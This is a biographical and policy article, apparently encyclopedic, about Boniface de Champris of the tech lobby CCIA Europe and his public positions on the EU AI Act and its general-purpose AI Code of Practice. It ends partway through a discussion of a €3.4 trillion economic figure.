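# Boniface de Champris: career and public positions at CCIA Europe

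## His education, career and post at CCIA Europe

Boniface de Champris is AI Policy Lead at CCIA Europe, the Brussels office of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. According to his CCIA staff biography, *Boniface de Champris*, he leads the association's advocacy on artificial intelligence "and adjacent policy areas". His work has mostly concerned the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He joined in early 2023, while the EU institutions were still negotiating the Act's text, and has since worked on its implementation and amendment.

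### Education and earlier work

De Champris has a master's in French and German law from the University of Paris Nanterre and an LLM, a postgraduate law degree, from the University of Potsdam in Germany. He also has an executive master in law and artificial intelligence from the Brussels School of Competition and a master's from the College of Europe, which was in European interdisciplinary studies according to Lexxion's *Boniface de Champris*, a biography on the legal publisher's site. Techritory's *Boniface de Champris*, a conference biography, lists the same four degrees and fluency in French, German and English.

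None of these biographies gives a date for any degree, so it is unclear whether he took the executive master, the only one of the four with AI in its title, before or after CCIA Europe hired him to work on AI.

His first known post was a traineeship in the World Trade Organization team of the Legal Service at the European Commission, the EU's executive. He then worked on EU and French digital policy as a consultant at a public affairs agency, which advises clients on legislation and dealing with policymakers. His Lexxion and Techritory biographies both give as examples content moderation (what platforms must or may take down), data flows, data protection, and platform liability (when platforms are legally responsible for what users post). Neither lists AI, though several of these subjects border on it. The biographies and his new employer's release announcing his arrival do not name the agency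 or its clients.

### From Policy Manager to AI Policy Lead

That release, CCIA Europe's *CCIA Strengthens Brussels Office With New AI and Competition Policy Hires* (2023), dated 7 February 2023, introduced de Champris as a Policy Manager who would help the office "expand its work" on AI. It also introduced Aleksandra Zuchowska as a new manager for competition policy. Christian Borggreen headed the office at the time. CCIA Europe then quoted de Champris as Policy Manager in two press releases, both titled *AI Act* (2023), on 11 May and 14 June.

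He still had that title in December 2023, when CCIA Europe (2023) responded to the political deal on the Act. On 2 February 2024, CCIA Europe (2024) quoted him as Senior Policy Manager, so he was promoted between those dates. He kept the senior title until at least December 2025.

On 11 February 2026, CCIA Europe announced his promotion to AI Policy Lead in *CCIA Expands Brussels Team with Two New Policy Hires and Promotions* (2026), and credited him with a central part in its work on the AI Act and the accompanying codes of practice. CCIA Europe's *AI Omnibus* (2026), a press statement from March 2026, uses the new title. CEPIC's *Boniface de Champris*, a speaker page for a session on AI and copyright on 6 May 2026, instead lists him as "AI Policy Officer". The rest of that page follows CCIA's own biography almost phrase for phrase, so this is probably a loose rendering of the same title.

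### CCIA Europe, its members and its money

CCIA is a not-for-profit association founded in 1972, with its main office in Washington, DC, and others in Brussels and the United Kingdom. CCIA says its members together employ more than 1.6 million people and invest more than $100 billion in research and development. It lobbies, goes to court against laws it considers unconstitutional or harmful to innovation, and runs a research centre that publishes economic studies. Journalists and critics tend to name the same few members. Foo, reporting for Reuters in February 2024, named Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta, as did the research group SOMO in *Innovation or irrelevance*. Brussels Signal's *Not so smart AI Act's unclear restrictions could hurt development* (2024) added X.

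CCIA Europe's Brussels office is small, with eleven posts on its staff list, from a junior policy associate to Daniel Friedlaender, who succeeded Borggreen as Senior Vice President and Head of Office. De Champris holds the only post with AI in its title. Colleagues cover related fields. For example, according to the February 2026 release, a new intellectual property manager handles copyright and another colleague handles cybersecurity.

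The office's spending is harder to establish. Organisations that lobby the EU institutions declare their costs and staff in a public database, the EU Transparency Register. LobbyFacts, a website that republishes the register's data, has a copy of CCIA's entry, *Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA)*, which lists lobbying costs of between €400,000 and €499,999 for 2018 and the equivalent of four full-time lobbyists. LobbyFacts flagged both figures as unusually high and possibly over-declared. They also predate de Champris's arrival by five years, and the office has clearly changed since, so they are a poor guide to its present budget. Siviq, which reproduces American tax filings, shows gross receipts of $41.7 million for CCIA in 2024, but this is the whole association's income, not its EU lobbying budget, and most of the association's activities have nothing to do with Brussels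 or AI.

CCIA's largest members also lobby the EU directly, and spend far more than the association declared. *Tech giants top lobbying spending*, an Agence Europe news item on a 2026 ranking of corporate lobbying, put Meta at €10 million, Amazon at €9 million and Apple at €8 million. These companies don't depend on CCIA Europe to reach officials, but a trade association can add a common position that no single company has to defend as its own.

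The ranking uses such spending as a measure of influence, and so do its critics. According to research by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, ten big spenders in the digital sector raised their spending from €40 million to €49 million in two years (Euronews, 2025). One of the ten, Digital Europe, is a business lobby group whose members include many of the same big technology companies. Such totals cover lobbying on all digital laws, so they don't show how much went to the AI Act, let alone to the work of one policy lead.

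### What the job involves

Much of the office's output is written. Before or during a negotiation, the office publishes a position paper that goes through a draft law and recommends changes. CCIA Europe's *Towards a balanced and future-proof AI Act* (2023) did this in July 2023 for the last round of talks on the AI Act, and its *Simplifying AI rules for a competitive Europe* (2026) did so in January 2026 for the AI Omnibus, a set of amendments to the Act. Both papers are written in the association's voice. CCIA's *European Council* page also lists narrower papers and letters, including recommendations on AI and the GDPR (the EU's data protection law) and an industry letter on AI standards, the technical specifications that companies can follow to meet the Act's requirements.

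CCIA Europe also hosts the European AI Roundtable, a series of face-to-face expert discussions, and has turned some of them into short video interviews. De Champris has the byline on two articles that present such interviews. CCIA Europe's *EU AI Act Implementation* (2024) presents five speakers' views on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The speakers include de Champris himself, Friedlaender, and Nicolas Moes of The Future Society, a non-profit organisation that works on AI governance. Moes wanted clear, codified rules on safety and fundamental rights, and a place for civil society in the drafting. *How Can Europe Stay Ahead in the AI Revolution?* (de Champris, 2025) consists of answers from Lama Nachman, who directs a research laboratory at Intel. De Champris's byline on these articles means that he edited or hosted them, and the opinions in them are each speaker's own.

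Private meetings with politicians leave fewer traces. Ireland is a partial exception because its law obliges lobbyists to file returns. In one return, Lobbying.ie's *Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA Europe)*, the association reported a meeting with James Geoghegan, a member of the Irish parliament, about the AI Omnibus, compliance timelines and the implementation of the AI Act. De Champris's portfolio covers these subjects, but the return is in the association's name, and Lobbying.ie's registration entry for CCIA Europe (2026) lists Friedlaender as the responsible person. The return is therefore evidence of the office's work but doesn't establish that de Champris was involved in the meeting.

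The same caution applies to the position papers. As the person in charge of AI advocacy, he very likely contributed a lot to them, but it is not possible to say which arguments he originated, which came from member companies, and which he only wrote up.

### How an attributable statement works

Most of what has been published under de Champris's name comes from press releases. These begin with the association's own account of an event, often at some length. A line such as "The following can be attributed to CCIA Europe's Policy Manager, Boniface de Champris" then introduces a few sentences in quotation marks. This line allows journalists to print the sentences as his without having spoken to him.

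News outlets attributed CCIA Europe's statement of 2 February 2024 in different ways. Diplomats from the EU's member states had endorsed the final text of the AI Act that day, and CCIA Europe wrote in its release that many of the new rules remained unclear and could slow down AI applications in Europe. Foo quoted the sentence in a Reuters story as something de Champris "said". Brussels Signal presented it as a warning from him and cut a clause from the middle about "victory" having come too early. Agence Europe's *AI Act, several sectoral organisations stress importance of ensuring proper implementation* used nearly the same words but attributed them to CCIA Europe, without mentioning de Champris. All three attributions were legitimate, but someone who read only the Reuters version could easily mistake a corporate statement for a remark in an interview.

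Agence Europe's choice is arguably the most accurate of the three, and the releases support it. In the May 2023 release, de Champris's quotation begins "CCIA Europe calls on EU lawmakers", which presents the position as the association's rather than his own. His quotation in the March 2026 release is a shorter, sharper version of the association's text above it, which already contains his main demand, a 12-month grace period for marking AI-generated content.

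The office quotes two people on major developments, but usually de Champris alone on routine steps such as a committee vote. Its response to the December 2023 deal first quotes Friedlaender, who regretted that speed had won out over quality and warned of damage to the European economy. It then quotes de Champris, who added that the Act lacked "vision and ambition".

He may well believe everything that appears under his name, but statements of this type cannot show whether he does. He would be expected to make them either way, because CCIA's declared mission in its American tax filing is to further the industry's interests, "including the business interests of our members". Unscripted remarks are slightly better evidence. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Policy Group CCIA Speaks Out Against AI Regulation* reports that, at a panel of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, he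 called it "highly problematic" that the EU would regulate the technology itself and not its uses. He chose his own words there, but he was representing CCIA, and his office had made the same argument in writing in June 2023.

### The AI Act and how the EU makes law

The AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. It sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out. The Act bans some practices outright, such as social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images from the internet. It places strict duties on the companies behind high-risk systems, which include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan, and safety components in critical infrastructure. Limited-risk systems carry mainly transparency duties, and the great majority of systems, with minimal or no risk, carry almost none.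 General-purpose models, such as large language models, are hard to classify this way because the same model can end up in a recruitment tool or a video game. Their providers therefore have separate duties, with extra ones for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm, or "systemic risk" in the Act's term. A voluntary code of practice offers providers one way to show that they comply. The AI Office, a unit of the Commission, is responsible for oversight. It dates from a decision of January 2024, as the law firm Bird & Bird noted in *AI Act on track to be formally adopted*. Arnold & Porter's *European Parliament adopts its version of AI Act* (2023) stressed that the rules cover providers and deployers whether or not they are established in the EU, which is why an association of largely American companies has so much at stake in them.

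The Commission drafts a law of this kind. The Parliament, which voters elect, and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each amend the draft and must both agree to the result. For the AI Act, as Clifford Chance recounted, the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, the Council settled its position in December 2022 and the Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. Negotiators from all three then met in a "trilogue", a series of closed talks to agree on a single text, which needs final approval from the Parliament and the Council. The AI Omnibus went through the same steps much faster. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) dates the Council's mandate to 13 March 2026 and the Parliament's to 26 March. Negotiators had a deal by 7 May, and the responsible committees backed it on 2 June by 93 votes to 4, with 15 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's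 *Provisional agreement on 'digital omnibus' gets green light* (2026).

De Champris's public statements closely follow the AI Act's legislative calendar. He made the first in May 2023, on the day the Parliament's committees voted on the Act, and the second in June, on the day the full Parliament voted. The July 2023 position paper was for the trilogue, the December statement responded to the resulting deal, and the February 2024 statement marked the member states' endorsement.

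## The AI Act negotiations, June 2023 to February 2024

The European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to IO+'s *MEPs ready to negotiate first-ever rules for safe and transparent AI*. The Commission's 2021 draft had attached duties to particular uses of AI, so a model with no fixed purpose mostly escaped them. Parliament wanted to close that gap for foundation models, then the usual name for large models that one company trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts that developers of these models would have had to answer to the authorities for reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. If the model generated content, they would also have had to disclose that its output was machine-generated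 and publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

De Champris's quotation that day was mild. He said the EU was about to lead the world in regulating AI, but "whether it will lead on AI innovation still remains to be seen", and he asked for rules that dealt with clearly defined risks and left developers some flexibility. CCIA Europe was much harsher in the text above his quotation, where it accused Parliament of abandoning the Act's risk-based approach.

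### The argument for regulating uses

CCIA Europe argues that the risk of AI lies in how people use it. On this view, the law should regulate whoever sells or uses a tool that screens job applicants, but not the language model inside it, which could also power an app that writes poems. The association wrote in June that the Act should "only regulate specific applications" that pose a clear threat. De Champris made the same point at the Cato Institute panel on 12 September, where he objected to the EU's focus on the technology itself. His listeners were probably sympathetic. A fellow panellist's outline of the discussion, on the anti-regulation blog Technology Liberation Front (2023), includes the questions of whether AI policy had become "fear-based" and whether innovators should be considered guilty until proven innocent.

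CCIA Europe concluded that duties on models also burden harmless applications. In *AI Foundation Models*, an explainer from September 2023, it objected that Parliament's additions would apply "irrespective of the risk models present or how they are used". This argument appears only in the association's text. The closest de Champris comes to it in his published quotations from these months is his June request for flexibility to build "useful AI applications".

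It is also the weakest step. Parliament's draft put the model duties on the model's developer, and the maker of a poetry app would have had none of them. The app would suffer only if the developer passed on its costs, delayed the model or kept it out of Europe, which is possible but needs a separate argument. The association had better grounds for its related complaint that the list of high-risk uses had grown too broad. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* reports that the Commission originally expected 5% to 15% of AI applications to be high-risk. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Tiered based regulation of AI foundation models to support SME innovation* cites researchers who thought the original definition could cover up to 58%.

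De Champris told the Cato panel that the requirements would "basically inhibit the development and use of cutting edge technology" in the EU, Broadband Breakfast reported. On 29 September he warned that Europe "risks stifling innovation" if the Act abandoned its risk-based approach. CCIA Europe had already written in June that the rules would overburden European developers. It did not quantify this burden in its June and September press releases.

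The 29 September quotation accompanied a CCIA Europe-led joint statement by 15 industry associations, published days before a round of talks that de Champris called a "make-or-break moment". *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) proposes rules for general-purpose systems and foundation models only when they are used for a high-risk purpose. It also calls for a shorter list of high-risk uses, no duplication of copyright and data protection law, and support for open-source AI. It says developers should be able to forbid high-risk uses of their models or limit their liability for what third parties do. Nine of the 15 signatories were national associations from six EU countries, so the position had a broader base than CCIA's own membership.

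### The argument for duties on developers

Gebru, Hanna, Kak and colleagues (2023) set out the opposing case in April 2023 in *Five considerations to guide the regulation of “General Purpose AI”*. The AI Now Institute, a research group that helped lead the work, counted more than 50 further signatories. They argued that many flaws come from the training data and from design choices that only the original developer made. Models had produced hate speech against minorities and had reproduced private details such as phone numbers and medical documents. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on such a model can test the tool and filter its output. But it usually has no access to the training data and cannot tell where the developer's own testing fell short, so it cannot repair the model.

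Gebru and colleagues also criticized the exemption that the industry most wanted to keep. Under the version of the Act that the member states agreed in 2022, a developer could avoid the duties on general-purpose AI by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions, unless it had reason to expect misuse. Gebru and colleagues called this a loophole that would let well-resourced companies use a standard disclaimer to pass responsibility to customers who lacked the means to handle it. CCIA Europe asked lawmakers to keep the exemption.

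Both sides argued by analogy. The software developer Willison (2023) reproduced a comment by Arthur Mensch of the French start-up Mistral AI, who compared foundation models to the programming language C. People can write malware in C, but governments ban the malware rather than the language. *Protect the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale technological risks, responds to a similar comparison between foundation models and a hammer. The institute argued that companies charge for access to their models and treat them as products, and that few other products can give someone instructions for making malware or a weapon. It added that biased training data will increase discriminatory output whatever the maker of the final product does. The comparison with C seems to fail here, because a programming language contains nothing learned from data, whereas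 a model's errors and biases carry over into the products built on it.

Rules on uses are still necessary, because the same error may be trivial in a poem and serious in a loan decision. Gebru and colleagues agreed that downstream firms should be responsible for the context in which they apply a model, so the disagreement was over whether rules on uses are enough.

The "European developers" in CCIA Europe's argument had different interests. Mistral and the German company Aleph Alpha built models, so duties on models would cost them money. Most small European firms were more likely to build on someone else's model. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, wanted an outside body to assess the providers of very large models, since compliance would otherwise fall on their smaller customers. It also wanted lighter treatment for models from start-ups and medium-sized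 firms. In a statement in Silicon Republic's *European SMEs raise issue with potential AI Act changes*, the alliance asked for compliance "at the source". Bruegel, a Brussels economic think tank, argued for a similar division because large developers can better afford compliance and a lapse by a firm with few customers does less damage.

### The deadlock and the charge of lobbying

By the autumn, Parliament and the Spanish presidency of the Council had proposed stricter rules for only the most powerful models, including tests before release and outside audits afterwards. On 10 November France, Germany and Italy blocked this and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead, as the researcher Jascha Bareis recounted in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech’s Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023). Bareis saw the episode as part of a long campaign by large technology companies to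 weaken the Act, with warnings about international competition as one of its main tactics.

Most of the evidence for that charge comes from Corporate Europe Observatory. *The lobbying ghost in the machine*, which the group published in February 2023, had already accused American companies of getting both Parliament and Council to postpone the question of general-purpose AI. Its November report counted 277 meetings on AI registered by members of the Parliament in 2023, of which 185 were with companies and trade associations. Senior Commission officials had held 97, of which 84 were with industry, twelve with civil society and one with academics. The group also obtained position papers through freedom of information requests. Google had told member states in September that the Act should cover only the most capable foundation models, and only in high-risk uses. Microsoft wanted to delete references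 to independent experts, and Meta sent a 134-page table with its own wording for dozens of articles.

Meeting counts are poor evidence of lobbying's effect, though they are good evidence of access. The position papers are stronger evidence because they show what the companies asked for. Google's request closely resembles the one that CCIA Europe and its partners published the same month, which is unsurprising because Google and Meta are CCIA members. Corporate Europe Observatory's November report does not mention CCIA or de Champris. Bram Vranken, a campaigner at the group, wrote in Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* that companies called for regulation in public but resisted any rules on foundation models in private. That accusation fits CCIA Europe and de Champris badly, because CCIA Europe openly opposed Parliament's rules on foundation models in press releases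 with his name on them.

European companies also resisted. Bareis and Vranken both describe pressure from Mistral and Aleph Alpha on their governments, and Cédric O, a former French minister, handled Mistral's lobbying. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl (2026) renewed the charge against large technology companies over the amendments to the Act proposed in late 2025.

### What the deal required

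Negotiators reached a deal late on 8 December 2023, after a final round that lasted 37 hours, according to *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (Breton, 2023). The deal gave every provider of a general-purpose model some duties, whatever customers use the model for. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists among them technical documentation for the AI Office, a policy for complying with copyright law, and information that helps downstream firms understand the model's abilities and limits. The last duty partly answers the complaint that downstream firms know too little about the models they use, although it doesn't let them fix any problems they find. Providers must also summarise the model's training content, and fully open-source models get lighter treatment, as Meyer (2023) reported for Fortune in *A lot of people aren’t happy with Europe’s new AI Act*.

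Providers of models with systemic risk have additional obligations. They must evaluate their models under *Article 55*, and Meyer's summary of the deal also mentions cybersecurity and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The Act assigns models to this group by capability. Since capability is hard to measure, the law presumes under *Article 51* that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists, and it can change the threshold as technology develops. The threshold was still in force in July 2026. The Commission has put the cost of training such a model at tens of millions of euros and has said that only a handful of companies make models with systemic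 risk.

CCIA Europe therefore lost on its central demand. A count of training operations measures the technology, regardless of how the model is used. But the heavier duties fall on few companies, and Microsoft, among others, had argued in October for rules on only the most capable models. Corporate Europe Observatory's claim in November that large companies had "largely succeeded" in keeping requirements off foundation models was premature.

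Its criticism of the high-risk rules has held up better. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act Negotiations Result in Half-Baked EU Deal* (2023), the association welcomed one change by name, the chance for developers to show that a system on the high-risk list does not in fact pose a high risk. The Commission's first draft had no such exit. In the version that became law, which European Commission's *Article 6* reproduces, a listed system escapes the high-risk duties if it poses no significant risk of harm and meets one of four conditions:

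- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished.
- It detects patterns in past decisions without replacing human review.
- It only prepares for an assessment.

Corporate Europe Observatory had called an earlier version of the exemption a "major win for Big Tech", and over a hundred civil society organisations protested that companies would decide for themselves whether the law applied to them. Parliament's own legal service raised a similar objection, which the final text partly addresses. The provider still makes the first judgement, but a system that profiles people is always high-risk, and a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasoning, register the system and show the documents to authorities on request.

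France and Germany had dropped their opposition by 2 February 2024, when the member states' diplomats endorsed the text. Brussels Signal attributed this to minor concessions and some behind-the-scenes pressure. In his statement for CCIA Europe that day, de Champris still complained of unclear rules but no longer asked for the Act to exclude models. He said that proper implementation would be "crucial" and that CCIA Europe was ready to support the new AI Office.

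### The warning about European champions

On 9 December, de Champris said in CCIA Europe's response to the deal that the Act might end up "chasing away the European champions" that the EU was so keen to strengthen. The association also warned of a possible "exodus" of European AI companies and talent. Breton, the EU commissioner in charge, instead called the Act a "launchpad" for start-ups. Meyer contrasted CCIA's reaction with that of Jeannette Gorzala, vice president of the European AI Forum, which represents AI entrepreneurs. She thought the provisions for smaller companies would strengthen European start-ups.

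In October 2025 Gorzala's own organisation, the European AI Forum, complained in *Digital Omnibus (Digital Package on Simplification)* that overlapping EU digital laws raised costs and slowed innovation. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which had wanted strict rules for large model providers, later asked for a delay. In *Why delaying AI Act enforcement is essential for European SMEs*, it pointed out that only eight member states had clearly designated the authorities that firms were supposed to consult. These complaints lend some support to de Champris's more modest claim that the rules would slow companies down, but they are not evidence that any company left. The Forum was also objecting to a whole set of laws, not only the AI Act.

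The prediction that companies would leave is untested and will be hard to test soon. The duties on general-purpose models began to apply only in August 2025. Those on high-risk systems, which affect many more companies, start in December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to an annotated copy of *Article 6*. De Champris named no company or date, and said only that the Act "might" have this effect. If a European developer did move abroad, someone would still have to show that the Act was the deciding reason, since the developer could have moved for capital, customers or computing power.

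## The code of practice for general-purpose AI and the call for a pause, 2024 to 2025

The AI Act sets broad duties for the makers of general-purpose models and leaves much of the practical detail to a code of practice. By the time drafting of the code began in September 2024, de Champris had stopped asking for the law not to regulate these models. He now argued that the drafters wanted more from companies than the Act required.

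### What the Code contains and what a signatory gains

Thirteen independent experts wrote the GPAI Code, with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). Companies choose whether to sign it. The Commission's page on the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, lists three chapters. The transparency chapter gives providers a standard form for documenting a model, and the copyright chapter covers the Act's requirement that they have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Both are meant for all providers of general-purpose models.

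In the third chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) address only the few models with systemic risk. They ask signatories to write a framework for managing such risks, assess each model before release, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and report to the AI Office. Signatories always have to consider four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

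The Commission says that following the Code means less paperwork and more legal certainty than proving compliance some other way. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must find their own way to meet them.

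### From the Roundtable to the third draft

CCIA Europe devoted the second meeting of its European AI Roundtable, on 16 October 2024, to the drafting of the Code. CCIA's *European AI Roundtable Tackles Challenges in Drafting GPAI Code of Practice* (2024) gives most space to Yann Padova, a lawyer who had co-written a study on the subject. He doubted that the views of almost 1,000 participants could be easily reconciled, and wanted the expertise of model developers to take priority. CCIA Europe complained that model providers made up only 5% of the participants. It thought this might contradict the Act, under which providers "participate in the drawing-up" of codes while others "may support" the process.

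That argument is weak, because the quoted words give providers a role in the drafting but no particular share of the seats. Also, five percent of almost 1,000 is nearly 50 participants, more than twice the number of companies that have since signed the whole Code. Few companies make such models, so they were bound to be a small minority in any open process.

De Champris said that "just seven months" remained to produce a code that gave developers legal certainty, but that the participants had shown "strong resolve" to keep the work on track.

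He was much less hopeful two months later. According to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the first draft came out on 14 November and the second on 19 December. In CCIA's *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), published the same day as the second draft, he called it "perplexing" that the new text was worse than the first in critical areas, and warned that "developer adherence to the Code is seriously at risk" without major improvements. The harshest line in that release, that the Code might become an "undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process, was the association's and not part of his quotation.

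The association also objected to treating small and large developers differently, which it said lawmakers had already rejected. But the Act leaves some room for this. Samwald and colleagues cite Article 56(5) to say that smaller firms may be exempt from some reporting.

The third draft appeared on 11 March 2025. De Champris told Euronews that it made "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor" and that "serious issues remain" (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). He also went through the changes between the second and third drafts on the *AI Governance Podcast*, presented by Shankar (2025). In June 2024, he had given an interview to the College of Europe's *CoEnnect Digital Policy Talks* on global AI standards and the Act's implications for companies.

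### Trade secrets

In December de Champris said the draft would "jeopardise the trade secrets and confidential information of companies", and in March he said its copyright and transparency obligations would threaten trade secrets. The worry is reasonable, because providers have to document how they built their models, and providers of models with systemic risk must also give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework.

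The final Code deals with much of this. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep such information confidential, and Samwald and colleagues apply that rule to everything signatories send under the safety chapter. Outside evaluators who need access to commercial secrets must also agree to protect them. For the transparency chapter, Andrews explains in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that authorities must request the information meant for them and state their legal basis. These rules limit who sees the information, but they don't rule out a leak.

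Stieffatre reported in *Following publication of code of practice on AI models, sector's major players* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade association that represents Microsoft and Adobe among others, welcomed the improved protection of trade secrets. De Champris's July statement no longer mentions trade secrets. CCIA Europe may have considered the point largely won, although Google still listed trade secrets among its concerns when it agreed to sign the code.

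Some members of the European Parliament thought the drafters had conceded too much. Brando Benifei, who had helped negotiate the Act for Parliament, said that model providers had "obtained important concessions". He and four colleagues, Michael McNamara, Axel Voss, Sergey Lagodinsky and Kim Van Sparrentak, accused the Commission of allowing public transparency measures to be removed at the last minute. They also complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft, while nobody had consulted Parliament on the changes. Both they and de Champris could have had a point, since their complaint was about what the public can learn and his was about what regulators and customers can learn.

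### External evaluations

De Champris and his association objected to outside testing at every stage. Padova raised the issue at the Roundtable, and CCIA Europe said in its December release that lawmakers had already dismissed the idea. De Champris complained of "burdensome external risk assessments" in March, and in July he cited external evaluations as his example of measures that were "overly prescriptive and disproportionate". According to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft*, the Code's first version already asked for independent expert testing before a model's release.

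The association has a good legal case. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate and test them, but not to bring in outsiders. Recital 114 mentions independent external testing only as one option alongside internal testing. Parliament and the Spanish presidency had wanted outside audits in autumn 2023, but the final Act doesn't require them. Elias Papadopoulos of DOT Europe, another industry group, also said the third draft's external assessments were "not an obligation in the AI Act itself".

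However, a code that explains how to meet a general duty will always be more specific than the duty. It matters more whether outside evaluation is a sensible way to find out what a model can do. Partnership on AI's *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* argues that it is, because no single team has all the expertise needed and because people are more likely to trust a result that the developer didn't produce. A developer that tests its own model also has a commercial interest in finding it safe enough to sell.

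The final Code requires external evaluators in addition to the company's own testing. A company can skip them if its model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that counts as a safe reference. It can also go ahead without them if it looked early and found nobody qualified, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Evaluators must get enough computing power, access where appropriate to a version of the model with the fewest safeguards, and enough time, which for most risks means at least 20 business days. These requirements are a real burden for a company that wants to release models quickly, but the exceptions make them less rigid than the association's earlier phrase "mandatory third-party assessment" suggests.

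Others thought the safety rules were too weak. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Centre for Democracy & Technology Europe, a digital rights group, said the third draft left the most serious risks to fundamental rights "optional". The five MEPs said the final text had weakened risk assessment further. Lazaro Cabrera's criticism still partly applies to the final Code because discrimination, for instance, is not one of the four risks that every signatory must assess. A provider examines it only if its own review identifies it as a systemic risk.

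In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily gave outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, deeper access. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that a pact six companies, including Meta, made with the White House in September 2026 also includes independent audits. These developments make it harder to argue that outside evaluation is unworkable. They don't settle whether the law should require it, since a company that grants access voluntarily can set the terms or withdraw it.

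### Copyright

De Champris said in July that the copyright section "has worsened" and contains new measures outside the Act's remit. He listed complaint-handling mechanisms, requirements for search engines, and "vague processes for developing new opt-out mechanisms". An opt-out is a rightsholder's notice excluding a work from text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis that AI training involves.

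At least two of these were not new. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Peukert and Castets-Renard, 2025) already mentioned a contact point and "the possibility to lodge complaints". On its blog, CCIA had criticised the third draft's process for setting opt-out standards. He may have meant that the final versions were stricter, but he didn't explain how in his statement.

The claim that these copyright measures fall outside the Act is only partly right. The Act requires a copyright policy that includes methods to identify and respect opt-outs, according to the copy of the chapter on artificialintelligenceact.eu, so rules on which opt-outs to respect are well within it. NEMO's *Final AI Code of Practice published by European Commission* says signatories must obey robots.txt, a file that tells automated crawlers which parts of a site to avoid. They must also respect other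 machine-readable signals if standards bodies adopt them, or if they are widely used and endorsed at EU level. The complaint mechanism is more open to dispute because the Act doesn't mention one, though a copyright policy would be hard to enforce if rightsholders had no way to report a breach.

Rightsholders had the opposite complaint. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, said the third draft raised the question of "whether no code is better than this code". He argued that copyright law requires a company to have lawful access to a work, whereas the draft only called for AI companies to make their best efforts. CEPIC, which represents picture agencies, wrote in *From Bad to Worse* (2025) that the draft "overwhelmingly favours AI developers".

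The final chapter doesn't weaken copyright law. A company that follows every measure in it can still lose a copyright case, because adhering to the Code doesn't count as complying with that law. This partly addresses Gammeltoft's concern, but it also gives signatories less legal certainty than they might have hoped for.

### Deadlines and the call for a pause

De Champris's complaint about time is his best supported. CCIA Europe objected in December 2024 that stakeholders had only ten days to review the first draft. The third draft was about three weeks late, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The final text, due on 2 May 2025, came out on 10 July, 23 days before the duties began to apply. He pointed out that day that the Commission still hadn't published its guidelines on who counts as a provider. TechInformed reported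 that they followed about a week later.

Some of the delay was the kind his association had asked for. In December it had urged the Commission to give stakeholders more time and take their comments into account, and the experts then postponed the third draft to do that. The Commission also had an answer to the demand for a "fair compliance window". Companies had to comply from the first day, but the AI Office could not enforce the rules on new models until a year later, in August 2026, or on existing ones until August 2027.

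On 26 June 2025, while EU leaders were meeting in Brussels, CCIA Europe called for a "stop-the-clock" intervention. It wanted them to instruct the Commission to postpone the Act until the missing standards and guidance existed. De Champris said the Commission should "pause and simplify". But the leaders could not suspend the Act themselves. To delay the rules on models, an amendment would have had to pass through all three EU institutions in the five weeks before 2 August.

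The call had some political support. Agence Europe reported that Poland, the Czech Republic and Germany were increasingly open to the idea, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, had said in early June that the EU should not rule out postponing parts of the Act if standards were late. In July the Commission said it would not delay enforcement at that time. The rules on general-purpose AI models applied from 2 August 2025 as planned, although the EU later postponed the duties on high-risk systems.

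#### The €3.4 trillion figure

De Champris argued that a pause would help turn the EU's "€3.4 trillion AI promise into reality". CCIA Europe described the figure as a Commission projection of what AI would add to the economy by 2030. But it appears to come from Amazon, a CCIA member, and most of it is not about AI.

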